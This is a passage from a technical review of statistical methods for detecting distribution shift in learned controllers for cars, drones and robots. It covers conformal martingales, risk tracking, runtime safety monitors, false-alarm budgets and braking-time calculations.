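| 0.05 | 4,000 | 47 | 126 | 146 |

Restarting makes almost no difference when the drift begins with the first reading. When the drift begins after 4,000 ordinary readings, the restarting portfolio detects it 2 to 2.7 times as fast as the conditional martingale. For the slowest drift, the mean has moved 1.3 standard deviations when the restarting portfolio raises its alarm, compared with 2.7 for the conditional martingale.

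Wealth lost before the shift explains little of this difference, because every test still had a median wealth between 0.37 and 1 when the shift began. The older tests were slow because their bets took a long time to grow. The predictive rank martingale's learning rule has the same weakness. But the martingale could use restarts too, because its false-alarm bound holds for any betting rule based on earlier ranks.

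### The price of an unknown starting time

The drawback of restarts is that all the learners have to share the original unit of money. The one that starts after 4,000 ordinary readings receives about 2.5 millionths of it. To bring the total to 20, the threshold for α = 5%, this learner alone would have to multiply its money by about 8 million. The extra delay depends only on the logarithm of this number, because the money grows exponentially under a lasting shift.

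In the drift simulations, the median delay grew logarithmically, rising by 2.2 to 3.2 readings each time the ordinary period became 2.7 times as long. If that trend continued, extending the ordinary period from 4,000 readings to 72 million, or 1,000 hours of video, would add about 22 to 31 readings. The conditional martingale's delay grew linearly, by 21 to 25 readings per 1,000 ordinary ones, so the same extension would add 21 to 25 hours. Both estimates are extrapolations far beyond the data.

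Liu and colleagues prove that no test can avoid the logarithmic growth in detection delay if it limits the probability of ever raising a false alarm. This holds even if the test knows the exact distributions before and after the shift. The proof is roughly as follows. Suppose a test always detects the shift within k readings, and divide the readings from t to 2t into blocks of k. The probabilities of a first false alarm in these blocks add up to at most α, so in some block the probability is at most αk/t. If the shift begins at the start of that block, its k readings must provide enough evidence to trigger an alarm that would otherwise be extremely unlikely. Each reading provides a limited amount of evidence on average, so k must grow with the logarithm of t.

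A test with a guaranteed average run length escapes this growth, but it needs a high threshold from the start.

The restarting portfolio is hard to run on raw video because the fast version of the algorithm needs a lot of memory. A computer with 32 gigabytes of memory can handle only about 20,000 readings, or 17 minutes of video at 20 frames per second. With one score per drive, 20,000 readings would cover twice the 10,000 drives assumed earlier for a car's lifetime.

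The guarantees on delay are also much weaker than the measured results. Liu and colleagues say their theory assumes a fixed distribution after the shift and doesn't directly cover "nonstationary alternatives, such as recurring or gradual changes", so the drift results are purely experimental. Even for a sudden shift of one standard deviation at the first reading, with 1,000 calibration scores, their formula bounds the average delay at about 11,000 readings, while the simulated average was 23. Engineers can use the formula to see how the delay scales, but the bound is too loose to predict the delay itself.

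### Shifts too small for the calibration set

The conditional martingale of Shaer and colleagues includes a correction for calibration error. With 1,000 calibration scores and 95% confidence in the calibration set, this correction is equivalent to a rank signal of 0.043, so the wealth doesn't grow systematically until μ exceeds about 0.15. With 100 scores, μ has to exceed about 0.49. A drift that levels off below this threshold may never trigger an alarm.

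The penalty delays detection most when the calibration set is very small. Kuang and Xia tested both methods on blurred, noisy and otherwise corrupted photographs, using an image classifier's uncertainty as the score. With 20 calibration images, the predictive rank martingale reached 80% detection after 28 corrupted images, while the conditional martingale hadn't reached it after 5,000. With 50 calibration images, the two methods needed 20 and 94 corrupted images, respectively. These corruptions were sudden and severe, so the results are better evidence about the effect of calibration size than about gradual drift.

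A growing reference set can help because it adds ordinary readings from before the shift. In Liu and colleagues' image experiments, both fixed-reference tests often missed changes in brightness when they had 250 calibration images or fewer. With 100 calibration images and 1,000 ordinary images before the shift, the test with a growing set detected all 150 shifted streams.

A better betting rule can't fully compensate for a small calibration set. Kuang and Xia prove a limit on power for every test whose false-alarm bound holds whatever the distribution of the scores. For a shift from the start that moves the mean of a normal distribution by μ,

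power ≤ Φ(√n × μ − z)

where n is the number of calibration scores and z is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability α. For α = 5%, z is 1.645. With n = 100 and μ = 0.1, the limit is Φ(1 − 1.645), or about 26%, however long the test runs.

To see why, suppose the new readings have mean 0.1. There is a shift if the calibration scores have mean 0, but none if they also have mean 0.1. An endless stream of new readings would show exactly what the new distribution looks like, but the test can distinguish these two cases only by using the calibration scores. The average of 100 scores has a standard error of 0.1, as large as the difference the test has to detect.

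| Shift μ | Readings needed, relative to μ = 1 | Highest power, 100 scores | Highest power, 1,000 scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.5 times | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 0.2 | 21 times | 64% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1 | 85 times | 26% | 94% |
| 0.05 | 341 times | 13% | 47% |

These limits apply to a shift that stays at the given size. A drift that continues will eventually become large enough to detect, but the calibration set determines how large it must be. For example, with 20 calibration drives and one score per drive, no test can detect a lasting shift of less than about 0.56 with 80% power. The limit is lower if the shift begins later, because a test can also use the ordinary readings from before the shift.

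### Why validity for every calibration set is too much to ask

A test has no useful power if its false-alarm bound of α holds for every calibration set and every distribution of scores. Kuang and Xia prove that such a test's probability of detecting any shift is at most α.

If a bound of α on the false-alarm probability must hold for every calibration set without exception, the probability of an alarm after a real shift is also at most α. For any calibration set and any stream of shifted readings, there is a possible process that almost always produces readings like the shifted ones but occasionally, say once in a billion readings, produces one of the values in the calibration set. By an extraordinary coincidence, this process could have produced the entire calibration set. The new readings would then be ordinary, and any alarm would be false. The bound has to cover this case too, so the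 alarm probability must be at most α. Making the occasional values rarer brings the process as close as we like to the real shift, so the same limit applies to that shift.

The conditional martingale escapes this limit because its guarantee may fail for a small share δ of calibration sets.

### Limiting missed shifts

A bound on missed shifts has to specify the smallest shift that it covers. Stamtelis and Koutsopoulos (2026), in *Sequential Testing on Complex and High Dimensional Data Streams*, do this with the errors of a model trained on ordinary data. The model predicts or rebuilds each reading, and the test computes

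φ = (error − m)² − s²

where m and s are the mean and standard deviation of the error when there is no shift. The test caps errors at a value C. Without a shift φ averages 0, and a shift that makes the errors larger or more variable raises this average by an amount Δ.

The engineer chooses the smallest Δ that matters, Δ_target. The test tracks the running average of φ, raises an alarm if the average passes an upper threshold, and declares no shift if the average falls below a lower one. After each reading, the probability of a false alarm is at most α. For any shift of at least Δ_target, the probability of wrongly declaring no shift is at most β. Dividing α and β over all readings extends both bounds to the whole run.

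The guarantees assume that m and s are known exactly. They also assume that the model's errors are independent, or at least that earlier errors don't help predict later values of φ. A good predictive model may remove much of the dependence between readings, but if it predicted a road sign poorly for a full second, the errors during that second would still be related.

The published experiments don't test these bounds. At α = 5%, the upper threshold starts so high that the test can't raise an alarm before the 13th reading, whatever the errors are. But Stamtelis and Koutsopoulos report an average delay of 6 readings for attacks on a computer network. Their experiments must have used a lower threshold than the theorem's, so the low error rates they measured are not evidence for the theorem.

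The test is also poorly suited to gradual shifts. Early in a drift, the average of φ is close to 0, so the test may correctly find no substantial shift and stop before the drift has grown.

Stamtelis and Koutsopoulos also propose a CUSUM version that continues to monitor. At each reading it adds φ − Δ_target/2 to a running total that never falls below zero. With a guaranteed average run length of A readings, the average delay for a sudden shift of size Δ_target is at most about

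8C⁴ × ln A / Δ_target²

Again, a shift half as large takes four times as long to detect. The paper covers only sudden changes, but its argument should extend to a drift that passes Δ_target and stays above it. The total can't be below zero when the drift passes Δ_target, and it then rises on average at least as fast as after a sudden shift of size Δ_target. The guaranteed delay would start when the drift passes Δ_target, not when the drift begins.

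### Where the clock starts on a ramp

Published detection delays for gradual shifts depend heavily on where the measurement starts. In the braking tests of Yang and colleagues, the training range ends at a rain level of 10, and the delay is measured from 20. Rain between those levels is outside the training range but doesn't yet count as a shift.

Suppose the rain setting starts at 5 and rises by 0.2 per frame, and the detector raises an alarm at frame 75. The same alarm can have three different delays:

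| Start of the clock | Frame | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| The rain begins to increase | 0 | 75 frames |
| The setting leaves the training range, at 10 | 25 | 50 frames |
| The setting passes 20 | 75 | 0 frames |

Cai and Koutsoukos used slopes of 0.1 to 0.5 per frame, so the rain setting takes 20 to 100 frames, or 1 to 5 seconds, to rise from 10 to 20. A detector that reacts at 11 and one that reacts only at 20 can both have a delay of zero. Alarms between 10 and 20 are also hard to classify, because calling them false would penalise the more sensitive detector for responding to unfamiliar rain.

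The simulations by Kuang and Xia and by Liu and colleagues measure delay from the first drifted reading, when the mean has moved by as little as 0.015. The delays therefore include a period in which no test could reasonably be expected to detect the drift. The two papers also summarise the delays differently. At the slowest drift, the conditional martingale took 77 readings to reach 80% detection in one study and had a median delay of 64 readings in the other, which also used twice as many calibration scores.

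A study can avoid choosing a starting point for the shift by reporting how large the shift was at the alarm, such as the rain setting or the distance the mean had moved. It can also time the alarm relative to a failure, as Luo and colleagues did for the taxiing aircraft. The recency test raised its alarm 68 minutes before the controller began to fail consistently, the martingale on pretrained features 50 minutes before, and the martingale on pixels 65 minutes after.

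## Does an alarm mean that the system is in danger?

The tests described so far raise an alarm when the data change, but such a change doesn't always affect how well the machine works. A controller can cope with unfamiliar scenery yet fail on images that look almost normal.

### Harmless and harmful shifts

In *Task-Driven Detection of Distribution Shifts with Statistical Guarantees for Robot Learning*, Farid, Veer and colleagues (2021) trained a simulated drone to fly between obstacles, then tested it on a new kind of course with four randomly placed obstacles. How close the drone came to the obstacles hardly changed on average. Two standard detectors based on the confidence of the controller's output still flagged 98.6% and 100% of the new test sets. Some of these alarms come from poor calibration, since both detectors also raised too many alarms in the training environments.

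In *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios*, Lin, Dutta and colleagues (2025) found a similar mismatch with a simulated cart that balances a pole. They varied gravity and the pole's length and mass. Under many settings, the cart moved very differently than it had in training, yet a small neural network still kept the pole upright.

The opposite mismatch, in which a small change in the input causes a serious error, is more dangerous. The attack that Cai and colleagues simulated on the braking system barely changes the camera image, but it makes the car overestimate the distance and fail to brake.

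### Tracking the error

*Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2022) tests whether the model's error has grown. Each output has a loss between 0 and 1. For the braking system, the loss could be 1 if the distance estimate is more than a metre off and 0 otherwise. The running risk is the expected loss, averaged over all readings so far. The null hypothesis is that the running risk never exceeds the expected loss on ordinary data by more than a tolerance the engineer chooses.

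The test compares two bounds:

1. Before deployment, labelled ordinary data give an upper confidence bound U on the ordinary risk. This bound is wrong with probability at most δ₁.
2. In operation, a confidence sequence gives a new lower bound L on the running risk after every reading. The probability that any of these bounds is ever wrong is at most δ₂.
3. The detector raises an alarm when L > U + tolerance.

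A false alarm can occur only if one of the bounds is wrong, so the probability of ever raising one is at most δ₁ + δ₂. In Podkopaev and Ramdas's simulations with 1,000 labelled readings, U was about 2.5 percentage points above the measured error. With a tolerance of 5 points, L must therefore rise about 7.5 points above that error to trigger an alarm. The data may keep drifting during the test, but the readings must be independent, so raw video is a problem here too because its consecutive frames are correlated.

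The running average also reacts slowly to a late shift. Suppose a model makes errors on 5% of its first 10,000 readings and on 50% after that. With a tolerance of 5 percentage points, the running risk takes another 1,250 readings to pass 10%, and the lower bound takes even longer. To address this, Podkopaev and Ramdas start a new test at every reading. This guarantees an average run length, the expected number of readings before a false alarm, of at least 1/(δ₁ + δ₂), but it no longer bounds the probability of ever raising a false alarm.

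In one experiment, a network trained on clean handwritten digits was tested on digits that were blurred, overlaid with a zigzag line, or moved sideways. Only the moved digits consistently raised the error beyond the tolerance of 10 points, although to a person, moving a digit is arguably the mildest of the three changes.

### What conformal martingales miss

Podkopaev and Ramdas also tried conformal test martingales on a simulated problem with two overlapping classes. In the ordinary data, 25% of readings belong to the first class, and the classifier's error is about 13%. If that share jumps to 75%, the error doubles to about 26%. None of the martingales detected the jump when the stream began after it. When 100 ordinary readings came first, only a small fraction of the martingales detected it.

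They then compared two slow drifts. In one, the share of the first class rose from 10% to 45%, and the error averaged about 13%, the same as on ordinary data. In the other, the share rose from 50% to 85%, and the error increased from about 19% to 29%. The martingales behaved much the same in both.

This failure comes partly from the version of the test. These martingales use a growing reference set with few or no ordinary readings, so they mostly respond to changes within the stream, and the share rises by 35 points in both drifts. A large fixed calibration set would make the sudden jump much easier to detect, but it wouldn't reliably separate the two drifts, because exchangeability doesn't depend on how much error is acceptable. Labels alone don't solve this either, since the scores in these experiments already used the true class.

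### Doing with fewer labels

Risk tracking needs the correct output for at least some readings. A car can get some of these outputs later, for example by checking an early distance estimate against how far it drove before reaching the obstacle. For others, a person has to look at the images.

Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, reduce the number of true labels needed. A second model guesses labels for a large unlabelled batch, and a small labelled batch corrects the resulting bias. In its simplest form,

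estimated risk = error on the unlabelled batch, by guessed labels + (error on the labelled batch, by true labels − error on the labelled batch, by guessed labels)

Suppose the error measured against guessed labels is 4% on 1,000 unlabelled frames. On 50 labelled frames, the error is 2% against the guessed labels and 6% against the true labels. The estimate is then 4 + (6 − 2) = 8%.

The estimate is unbiased however bad the guesses are, so the false-alarm bound is the same as for risk tracking. Good guesses make the estimate less noisy, so alarms come earlier. Methods that use no true labels have to assume that the deployed model's confidence remains accurate, which Zhang and colleagues point out is hard to check.

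The correction works only if the labelled frames come from the same distribution as the unlabelled ones. If a carmaker's labels come from a second sensor that works only in clear weather, the correction doesn't account for errors in fog.

A rise in error doesn't necessarily mean that a better decision exists. *Deciding When to Decide* (Zheng, Wiberg and Zhu, 2026) illustrates this with police districts. If demand for police grows evenly across a city, every districting plan performs worse, but the old boundaries may still be the best. The paper therefore tests how much worse the current decision is than the best available one. This is a sensible criterion for when to retrain a model. It is less useful for deciding whether a car should keep driving, because fog that blinds every possible controller is dangerous even though no other controller would do better.

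### Testing a robot's cost

A robot can often measure its own performance without a person labelling anything, since it can tell whether it lifted a mug. Farid and colleagues use this to test whether its average cost in new environments exceeds a bound that they prove for the training environments. Cost lies between 0 and 1. With probability at least 1 − δ, the controller's expected cost in the training distribution is at most

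average training cost + √R, where R = (D + ln(2√m / (δ/2)³)) / (2m)

Here m is the number of training environments, and D is a Rényi divergence that measures how far training moved the distribution over controllers from where it started. The detector raises an alarm if the average cost in n new environments exceeds this bound by more than √(ln(1/δ′) / (2n)). The false-alarm rate per batch of n environments is at most δ + δ′.

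One controller learned to grasp mugs from 500 simulated examples. With δ = 0.01, √R is at least 0.14, so the bound is at least 0.14 too (the paper gives it as 0.1, apparently rounded). If δ′ is 0.04 and the robot fails on its first two objects, its average cost of 1 exceeds 0.14 by 0.86, which is less than the 0.90 required for an alarm. After three failures, the required excess falls to 0.73, and the detector raises an alarm. When Farid and colleagues gave a real robot arm bowls instead of mugs, the alarm also came after three attempts. The theorem covers a single test on a number of trials fixed in advance, so the 5% bound may not hold if the detector checks after every grasp.

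They also placed real mugs over wider and wider areas. The detectors raised an alarm when the range reached half a metre.

A second hardware experiment used a small drone and a fan. The controller's only input is a depth image showing the positions of obstacles, so wind doesn't change that input until it has pushed the drone off course. The detectors raised an alarm after 10 flights at the highest wind speed, about 5 metres per second. They raised none in easier obstacle fields. In fields with narrower gaps, the evidence from 10 flights was too weak for an alarm.

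The method can also declare that performance is no worse than in training, with a bound on how often this is wrong. It returns "unknown" when neither conclusion has enough support, so a low rate of wrong declarations doesn't mean that the detector catches most harmful shifts. For the mug controller, the method can never declare that performance is no worse than in training, however many grasps succeed. That would require a cost below the average training cost minus √R, and that threshold is negative here.

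The main drawback is that the robot has to incur the cost before the shift can be detected, which is acceptable for three failed grasps but not for three collisions. Farid and colleagues suggest using predicted costs instead.

### Can a detector adapt to a dangerous drift?

*WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitor that adapts to mild changes in the inputs and raises an alarm only when it can't adapt. It needs labels because its score is the model's prediction error. A separate martingale tracks the inputs alone. When that martingale detects a change, a classifier starts to estimate how much more common each kind of input has become, and the main test weights the calibration scores accordingly. If heavy rain is now three times as common, each calibration score from heavy rain counts three times as much relative to the rest.

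The null hypothesis is that the relation between inputs and correct outputs hasn't changed and that the estimated weights are right. If only the main test raises an alarm, that relation has probably changed. If both tests raise one, the inputs have probably moved too far from the calibration data for weighting to help.

Prinster and colleagues compared the monitor with risk tracking on three data sets in which the relation between inputs and outputs changed. When the probability of ever raising a false alarm was bounded at 1%, the monitor needed 116 to 190 readings on average to detect the change, while risk tracking needed 537 to 803. Most of this advantage disappeared when both methods instead had a guaranteed average run length of 20,000 readings, with the monitor needing 102 to 156 readings on average and risk tracking 111 to 193.

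However, the adaptation can hide a dangerous drift. Suppose the distance estimate is off by half a metre on dry roads and by 5 metres in heavy rain, and 2% of the calibration frames show heavy rain. The average error is about 0.6 metres. If it then rains heavily all day, the average error rises to 5 metres, which is more than the stopping margin. But after weighting, an error of 5 metres is typical of the calibration data, so the p-values look ordinary and the monitor raises no alarm.

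The monitor also produces a range of plausible distances for each frame, and this range widens in the rain. The wider range would warn a controller that brakes for the shortest plausible distance, but the braking system's controller uses only the single best estimate, so it would get no warning.

Prinster and colleagues brightened some of the photographs that a classifier received, and tested three levels of this change. An ordinary conformal martingale raised an alarm at the mildest level. The adaptive monitor raised no alarm at the middle level, with 60% of the images altered, but raised one at the strongest, with 70% altered. Whether the middle level is harmless depends on how much loss of accuracy the application can tolerate, which isn't part of the null hypothesis.

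Earlier versions of the paper claimed that the p-values are independent without an extra condition, but a counterexample with three observations shows that this is false. The corrected theorem requires that, once the set of past readings is known, their order gives no further information about the next reading. Video violates this condition because each frame mostly resembles the one before it.

### Predicting collisions directly

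Lin and Lee argue that engineers should monitor safety itself rather than distribution shift. People start to ignore alarms when too many are needless, as happens with medical monitors, and if a network abstains when there is no human driver, nobody is in control. They propose to "monitor and recover" instead.

Lin and colleagues monitor a car with a network that predicts its path five time steps ahead. The monitor computes the safety margin, which is the smallest predicted distance to any obstacle minus the required minimum distance. It raises an alarm when the margin is smaller than an allowance for prediction error.

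They tested this in two simulations. In one, a small car drove through a square of corridors, and the shift removed five of the controller's 21 lidar beams. In the other, a race car shared a track with other cars, and the shift increased their number from one to as many as five. In the table, recall is the share of safety violations that the monitor predicted, and precision is the share of its alarms that were correct.

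| Allowance for prediction error | Recall, missing beams | Precision, missing beams | Recall, more cars | Precision, more cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 100% | 82% | 71% |
| Ordinary conformal | 56% | 85% | 90% | 67% |
| Adaptive conformal | 56% | 92% | 97% | 54% |
| Adaptive, with retraining | 94% | 76% | 98% | 59% |

With retraining, warnings came an average of 4.8 to 4.9 steps ahead, out of a possible five. But retraining uses data from the same kind of shift, so these results don't apply when the corridor car loses its lidar beams for the first time. In that case recall is 56%, so the monitor misses almost half the violations.

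The studies also assume that the monitor has error-free information about the car's position and all the obstacles. When the camera network in the braking system fails, it gets the distance to the obstacle wrong. A monitor that relied on the same estimate would predict a safe stop just before the crash, so the monitor would need an independent sensor.

### Bounded shifts and average guarantees

The allowance in such a monitor has to remain valid when the data shift. *Robust Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification under Distribution Shift* (Zhao, Hoxha and colleagues, 2023) keeps it valid by assuming a limit on the statistical distance between the old and new distributions, much as Hashemi and colleagues do for simulated data. For a 90% guarantee, the limit on the total variation distance has to be below 0.1.

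Lin and colleagues estimated this distance in their two simulations. For in-distribution runs, it was 0.142 and 0.159, while the largest valid limits their calibration sets allowed were 0.08 and 0.03. They conclude that one can't assume even in-distribution data will stay within the limit.

This result needs some caution because the calibration sets were small. They contained one reading per run, from about 60 runs in the first study and no more than about 15 in the second. The estimated distance between such small samples tends to be well above zero even when the distributions are identical. The result still shows that a few dozen runs can't confirm that the limit holds.

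The robust method's measured performance also looks wrong. With the same calibration scores, its allowance should never be smaller than that of standard conformal prediction. But on ordinary corridor runs, its allowance was large enough only 41% of the time, compared with 92% for standard conformal prediction. A shift can't explain this, so the comparison probably contains an error, and the table above leaves out the robust method.

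Adaptive conformal prediction needs no limit on the shift. It adjusts the error level that determines the allowance after each prediction:

new level = old level + 0.005 × (0.1 − miss)

Each step scores 1 if it is a miss, meaning that the true margin fell short of the prediction by more than the allowance, and 0 otherwise. Each miss lowers the level, which makes the next allowance larger. For any data, the number of misses in T steps is at most 0.1T + 21, so the long-run miss rate can't stay above 10%.

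We can conclude little from this bound about any particular moment. In a corridor run of 200 steps, it permits 41 misses, or about 20%. Even if the miss rate were exactly 10%, the monitor could be right for 180 steps on a straight corridor and wrong for the last 20 before a collision. The correction also comes late, because the true margin is known only after the five predicted steps have passed.

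A similar limit applies to the monitor in *Streaming Failure Forecasting* (Jadhav, Beriwala and colleagues, 2026), which is for robots controlled by networks that turn images and written instructions into movements. It learns after each task from whether the robot succeeded. The researchers replayed 434 recorded runs of real robot arms and switched the task or the control network without warning. With these switches, their monitor had an AUROC of 0.66, while one that didn't keep learning had 0.54, close to chance. The learning monitor's alarm threshold keeps the false-alarm rate over N successful runs within 21/N of the target, but this guarantee is also an average over all conditions, and it doesn't cover missed failures.

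Another option is to prepare for shifts before deployment. *SAFECAST* (2026) trains and calibrates a failure detector on altered examples. This improved failure detection under shift, but it doesn't restore the conformal guarantee for arbitrary shifts.

### Recovering instead of stopping

For the recovery half of the proposal, Lin and Lee describe a program that alters unfamiliar images to resemble the training data. A learned rule picks the sequence of operations, such as removing noise and evening out brightness, that brings the new data closest to a stored validation set. The network that uses the images needs no retraining. The program recovered part of the accuracy that image classifiers had lost to bad weather and image corruption.

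Those tests involved classifiers rather than vehicles. An image that looks ordinary again may still lack the information that the fog removed, and a filter that removes raindrops could also remove a distant cyclist. If the shift detector receives only the altered image, it is also less likely to raise an alarm.

### The case for testing the inputs

Input tests need no labels, and they can respond to the first strange frames, before any harm occurs. The detector with stored lidar scans often raised an alarm before the racing car crashed, and the recency test did so before the aircraft controller failed. A cost-based test could have responded only after performance began to drop.

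An alarm on a harmless shift also has some use. The evidence that a controller is safe comes from tests under particular conditions, and it no longer applies when the inputs stop resembling those conditions, even if the controller remains safe. The drone among four obstacles was safe, but Farid and colleagues knew this only because they had simulated many such flights.

Scores that ignore outcomes can predict failures better than scores trained on outcomes. In one of Jadhav and colleagues' simulated test suites, a simple measure of the distance between the robot's internal features and those of earlier successful runs had an AUROC of 0.81, compared with 0.75 for the monitor trained on both successes and failures. In another suite, the monitor did better, with an AUROC of 0.74 compared with 0.66 for the distance measure.

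An engineer can combine input tests with risk tracking by using an input test to select strange frames for a person to label. Those frames aren't a random sample, so risk tracking also needs labels for frames chosen at random. Otherwise it would overestimate the error because strange frames are overrepresented, and it would miss failures on frames that look ordinary.

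## What does a safety-critical system require of the test?

An alarm prevents an accident only if it comes early enough for a response and the response is safe. The designer must therefore set three limits before choosing a test: how many false alarms per hour the system can tolerate, what share of dangerous shifts the test may miss, and how much time must remain to respond after an alarm. A conformal bound helps with the first limit once the designer has converted it from a rate per window to a rate per hour. The other two depend on the shift and the machine.

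### A budget for false alarms and misses

Both kinds of error can cause crashes, so they draw on the same allowance. In the simplest model, the two contributions add up:

crashes per hour = (false alarms per hour × crash risk per false alarm) + (dangerous shifts per hour × share missed × crash risk per miss)

Suppose a manufacturer allows 2 crashes per 10 million hours of driving. In this invented example, the detector raises a false alarm every 1,000 hours, and one unnecessary response in 10,000 causes a crash. False alarms therefore cause 1 crash per 10 million hours, which is half the allowance. A dangerous shift occurs every 10,000 hours, and one missed shift in 100 ends in a crash. Without a detector, such shifts would cause 10 crashes per 10 million hours, so the detector may miss at most 10% of them to stay within the remaining allowance of 1 crash.

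If false alarms became twice as common, they would use up the whole allowance, so even a detector that never missed a shift would not be good enough. One false alarm every 100 hours would cause as many crashes as the shifts themselves. A gentler response to alarms can help more than a better threshold. If only one unnecessary response in 100,000 caused a crash, the original detector could miss 19% of shifts and stay within the allowance.

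An alarm that comes too late to prevent the crash should count as a miss, but published results rarely count it that way. Cai and Koutsoukos, for example, count an alarm after any delay as a detection, so their experiment doesn't show how often the car could still have stopped.

### The time left after an alarm

In the braking system, a typical car approaches at 27 metres per second and starts about 100 metres from the stationary car. An average detection delay of 18 frames is 0.9 seconds at 20 frames per second, so the car covers about 24 metres before any response starts. The time left for the response is

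time left = (gap − stopping margin − v²/(2a)) / v − detection delay

where v is the speed and a is the strongest deceleration the brakes and tyres can achieve. The table assumes a stopping margin of 2 metres. It compares the 18-frame delay with one of 13 frames, which is close to the fastest average that Cai and Koutsoukos achieved without a false alarm.

| Strongest deceleration | Braking distance | Time left, 18-frame delay | Time left, 13-frame delay |
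|---|---|---|---|
| 8 m/s² | 46 m | 1.0 s | 1.3 s |
| 6 m/s² | 61 m | 0.5 s | 0.7 s |
| 5 m/s² | 73 m | 0.03 s | 0.3 s |

The first row is realistic for a dry road and the last for a wet one. Real rain would therefore trigger the alarm and leave almost no time to respond. A computer can apply the brakes within a few tenths of a second, but a driver who is looking at a phone can't.

These delays are also averages, whereas a safety budget needs a delay that the detector almost never exceeds. If one alarm in 20 took 30 frames, the car would travel 40 metres before that alarm. It would then have 0.4 seconds left on a dry road, and braking at 6 m/s² it could not stop in time.

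The calculation assumes that the shift begins when the car is 100 metres from the obstacle. If heavy rain began ten minutes earlier, the alarm should have come long before that point, and the detection delay does not reduce the distance available for braking. A shift can also begin later, while the car is already braking. A car that starts at 27 metres per second and brakes steadily to a stop in seven seconds is still moving at 19 metres per second after two seconds, with about 51 metres to go. If the distance estimate then fails and the controller releases the brakes for 0.9 seconds, the car must then brake at 5.7 m/s² to stop 2 metres short of the obstacle.

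### How many clean runs are enough?

The false-alarm part of the budget needs evidence from runs without a shift. If the detector raises a false alarm in a fraction r of such runs, and the runs are independent, the probability of seeing none in n runs is (1 − r)ⁿ. The 95% upper confidence limit is the rate at which this probability drops to 5%:

upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The limit is about 11% for Yang and colleagues' 26 clean runs and 2.7% for Cai and Koutsoukos's 108. Showing that fewer than one run in 1,000 has a false alarm takes 2,995 clean runs with no false alarms. A trial that allows one false alarm needs about 4,740 runs, and one that allows two needs about 6,290. The engineer has to fix these numbers beforehand, because extending the trial after each false alarm until the limit looks acceptable would make the stated confidence too high.

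A detector has to be much better than the requirement to pass such a trial reliably. If its true false-alarm rate is exactly one in 1,000 runs, it completes 2,995 runs without a false alarm only 5% of the time. At one in 10,000, it still fails the trial about a quarter of the time.

In a simulator, 2,995 runs of seven seconds add up to less than six hours of driving. The same number of half-hour drives on the road takes about 1,500 hours, and those drives have to vary as much as customers' drives do.

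Conformal calibration doesn't avoid this data requirement. With one score per run, 999 calibration runs are enough for a false-alarm rate of one in 1,000, but only on average over calibration sets. If an engineer uses the highest score in a single set of n runs as the threshold, the false-alarm rate will exceed one in 1,000 when none of those runs scores in the top 0.1% of ordinary runs. This happens with probability 0.999ⁿ. For 95% confidence in that set, the probability must be below 5%, which again takes 2,995 runs.

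Engineers need to test each new version of the detector, but they don't always need new drives to do so. They can replay recorded drives through it, since a detector that only observes doesn't change what the camera records. But if they adjust the threshold until the replayed drives cause no alarms, they can no longer use those drives as a test.

The miss rate has to be measured separately for each hazard. No misses in 92 runs of increasing rain give an upper limit of 3.2%, but only for rain that increases in that way. Yang and colleagues used 27 runs for most hazards, and even with no misses, that gives an upper limit of 10.5%, just above the 10% in the invented budget. Showing a miss rate below 10% takes 29 runs per hazard with no misses, which is feasible even for fifty known hazards.

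### When most alarms are false

When shifts are rare, most alarms can be false, whether the detector tests whole drives or single frames. Suppose one drive in 1,000 has a shift, and the detector catches every shift but also raises an alarm on 5% of normal drives. A million drives then produce 1,000 real alarms and 49,950 false ones, so about 2% of alarms are real. For each false-alarm rate, the table gives the share of alarms that are real and the number of normal drives, all without an alarm, needed to show that the rate is that low.

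| False-alarm rate per normal drive | Share of alarms that are real | Clean drives needed |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2% | 59 |
| 1% | 9% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 50% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 91% | 29,956 |

At a false alarm rate of 5% per drive, someone who makes 500 drives a year gets about 25 false alarms a year and one real alarm every two years. The false alarms are unlikely to be spread evenly across drivers. If the detector reacts to a particular road sign, a commuter who passes it every morning may get a false alarm each time, while other drivers get none.

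Needless alarms also lead people to ignore real ones. For a warning that relies on a driver, the useful detection rate is the share of shifts that the detector catches multiplied by the share of those alarms that the driver acts on. If the detector catches every shift but the driver has learned to ignore half the alarms, the rate is 50%. A less sensitive detector that catches 80% of shifts has a rate of 72% if the driver acts on 90% of its alarms. The threshold with the highest power in a simulation may therefore be the wrong one for a car with a driver.

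An automatic response doesn't depend on the driver's trust in the same way, but a driver who finds it annoying may switch off the whole system and lose any protection it gives on ordinary days.

### What the machine does after an alarm

Slowing down is the simplest response, and it works best early. Braking distance grows with the square of the speed. At a deceleration of 5 m/s², a car needs 73 metres to stop from 27 metres per second and 40 metres from 20. Braking hard risks a rear-end collision, since a following driver who sees an empty road ahead doesn't expect it. Stopping completely in a traffic lane is more dangerous, especially in fog.

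The response can therefore grow with the evidence, and a test martingale is well suited to this. The car could slow down gently when the gambler's wealth reaches 20 and start a full fallback when it reaches 100. If the bets are fair, the probability of ever triggering the response during the deployment is at most 5% for slowing down and 1% for the more hazardous full fallback.

Cai and Koutsoukos also envisage switching to a different control architecture or to human supervision. A simpler controller is easier to analyse than a neural network. But like a safety monitor, it needs its own sensor, such as radar, and engineers have to test it in the conditions that cause alarms.

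Switching also creates a hazard, because the car may alternate between two controllers that brake differently if the score hovers around the threshold. Requiring a period without alarms before the learned controller takes over again prevents this, but it also keeps the car on the fallback controller longer after each false alarm.

Handing over to a person takes the most time. The driver has to notice the alarm, look at the road, understand the situation and act within the 1.0 to 1.3 seconds that the braking example leaves on a dry road. The fog or glare that caused the alarm may make it hard for the driver to see. A handover is more realistic when the alarm comes well before any obstacle, for example when fog starts to thicken on an empty road. It isn't an option for a car with nobody on board. In an aircraft, the pilot can take over but can't pull over while working out what has happened.

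### What safety standards cover

Safety standards usually start from the operational design domain, the conditions in which the designer intends the system to work. This differs from the training distribution. If a manufacturer approves a braking system for rain settings up to 50 but trains it only on settings up to 20, a setting of 30 is inside the intended domain but out-of-distribution. An alarm there reveals a gap in the training data. The training data may also include snow when the manufacturer doesn't approve the car for it. A shift detector may then not raise an alarm when the car leaves its intended domain, so the car also needs a direct check on the weather.

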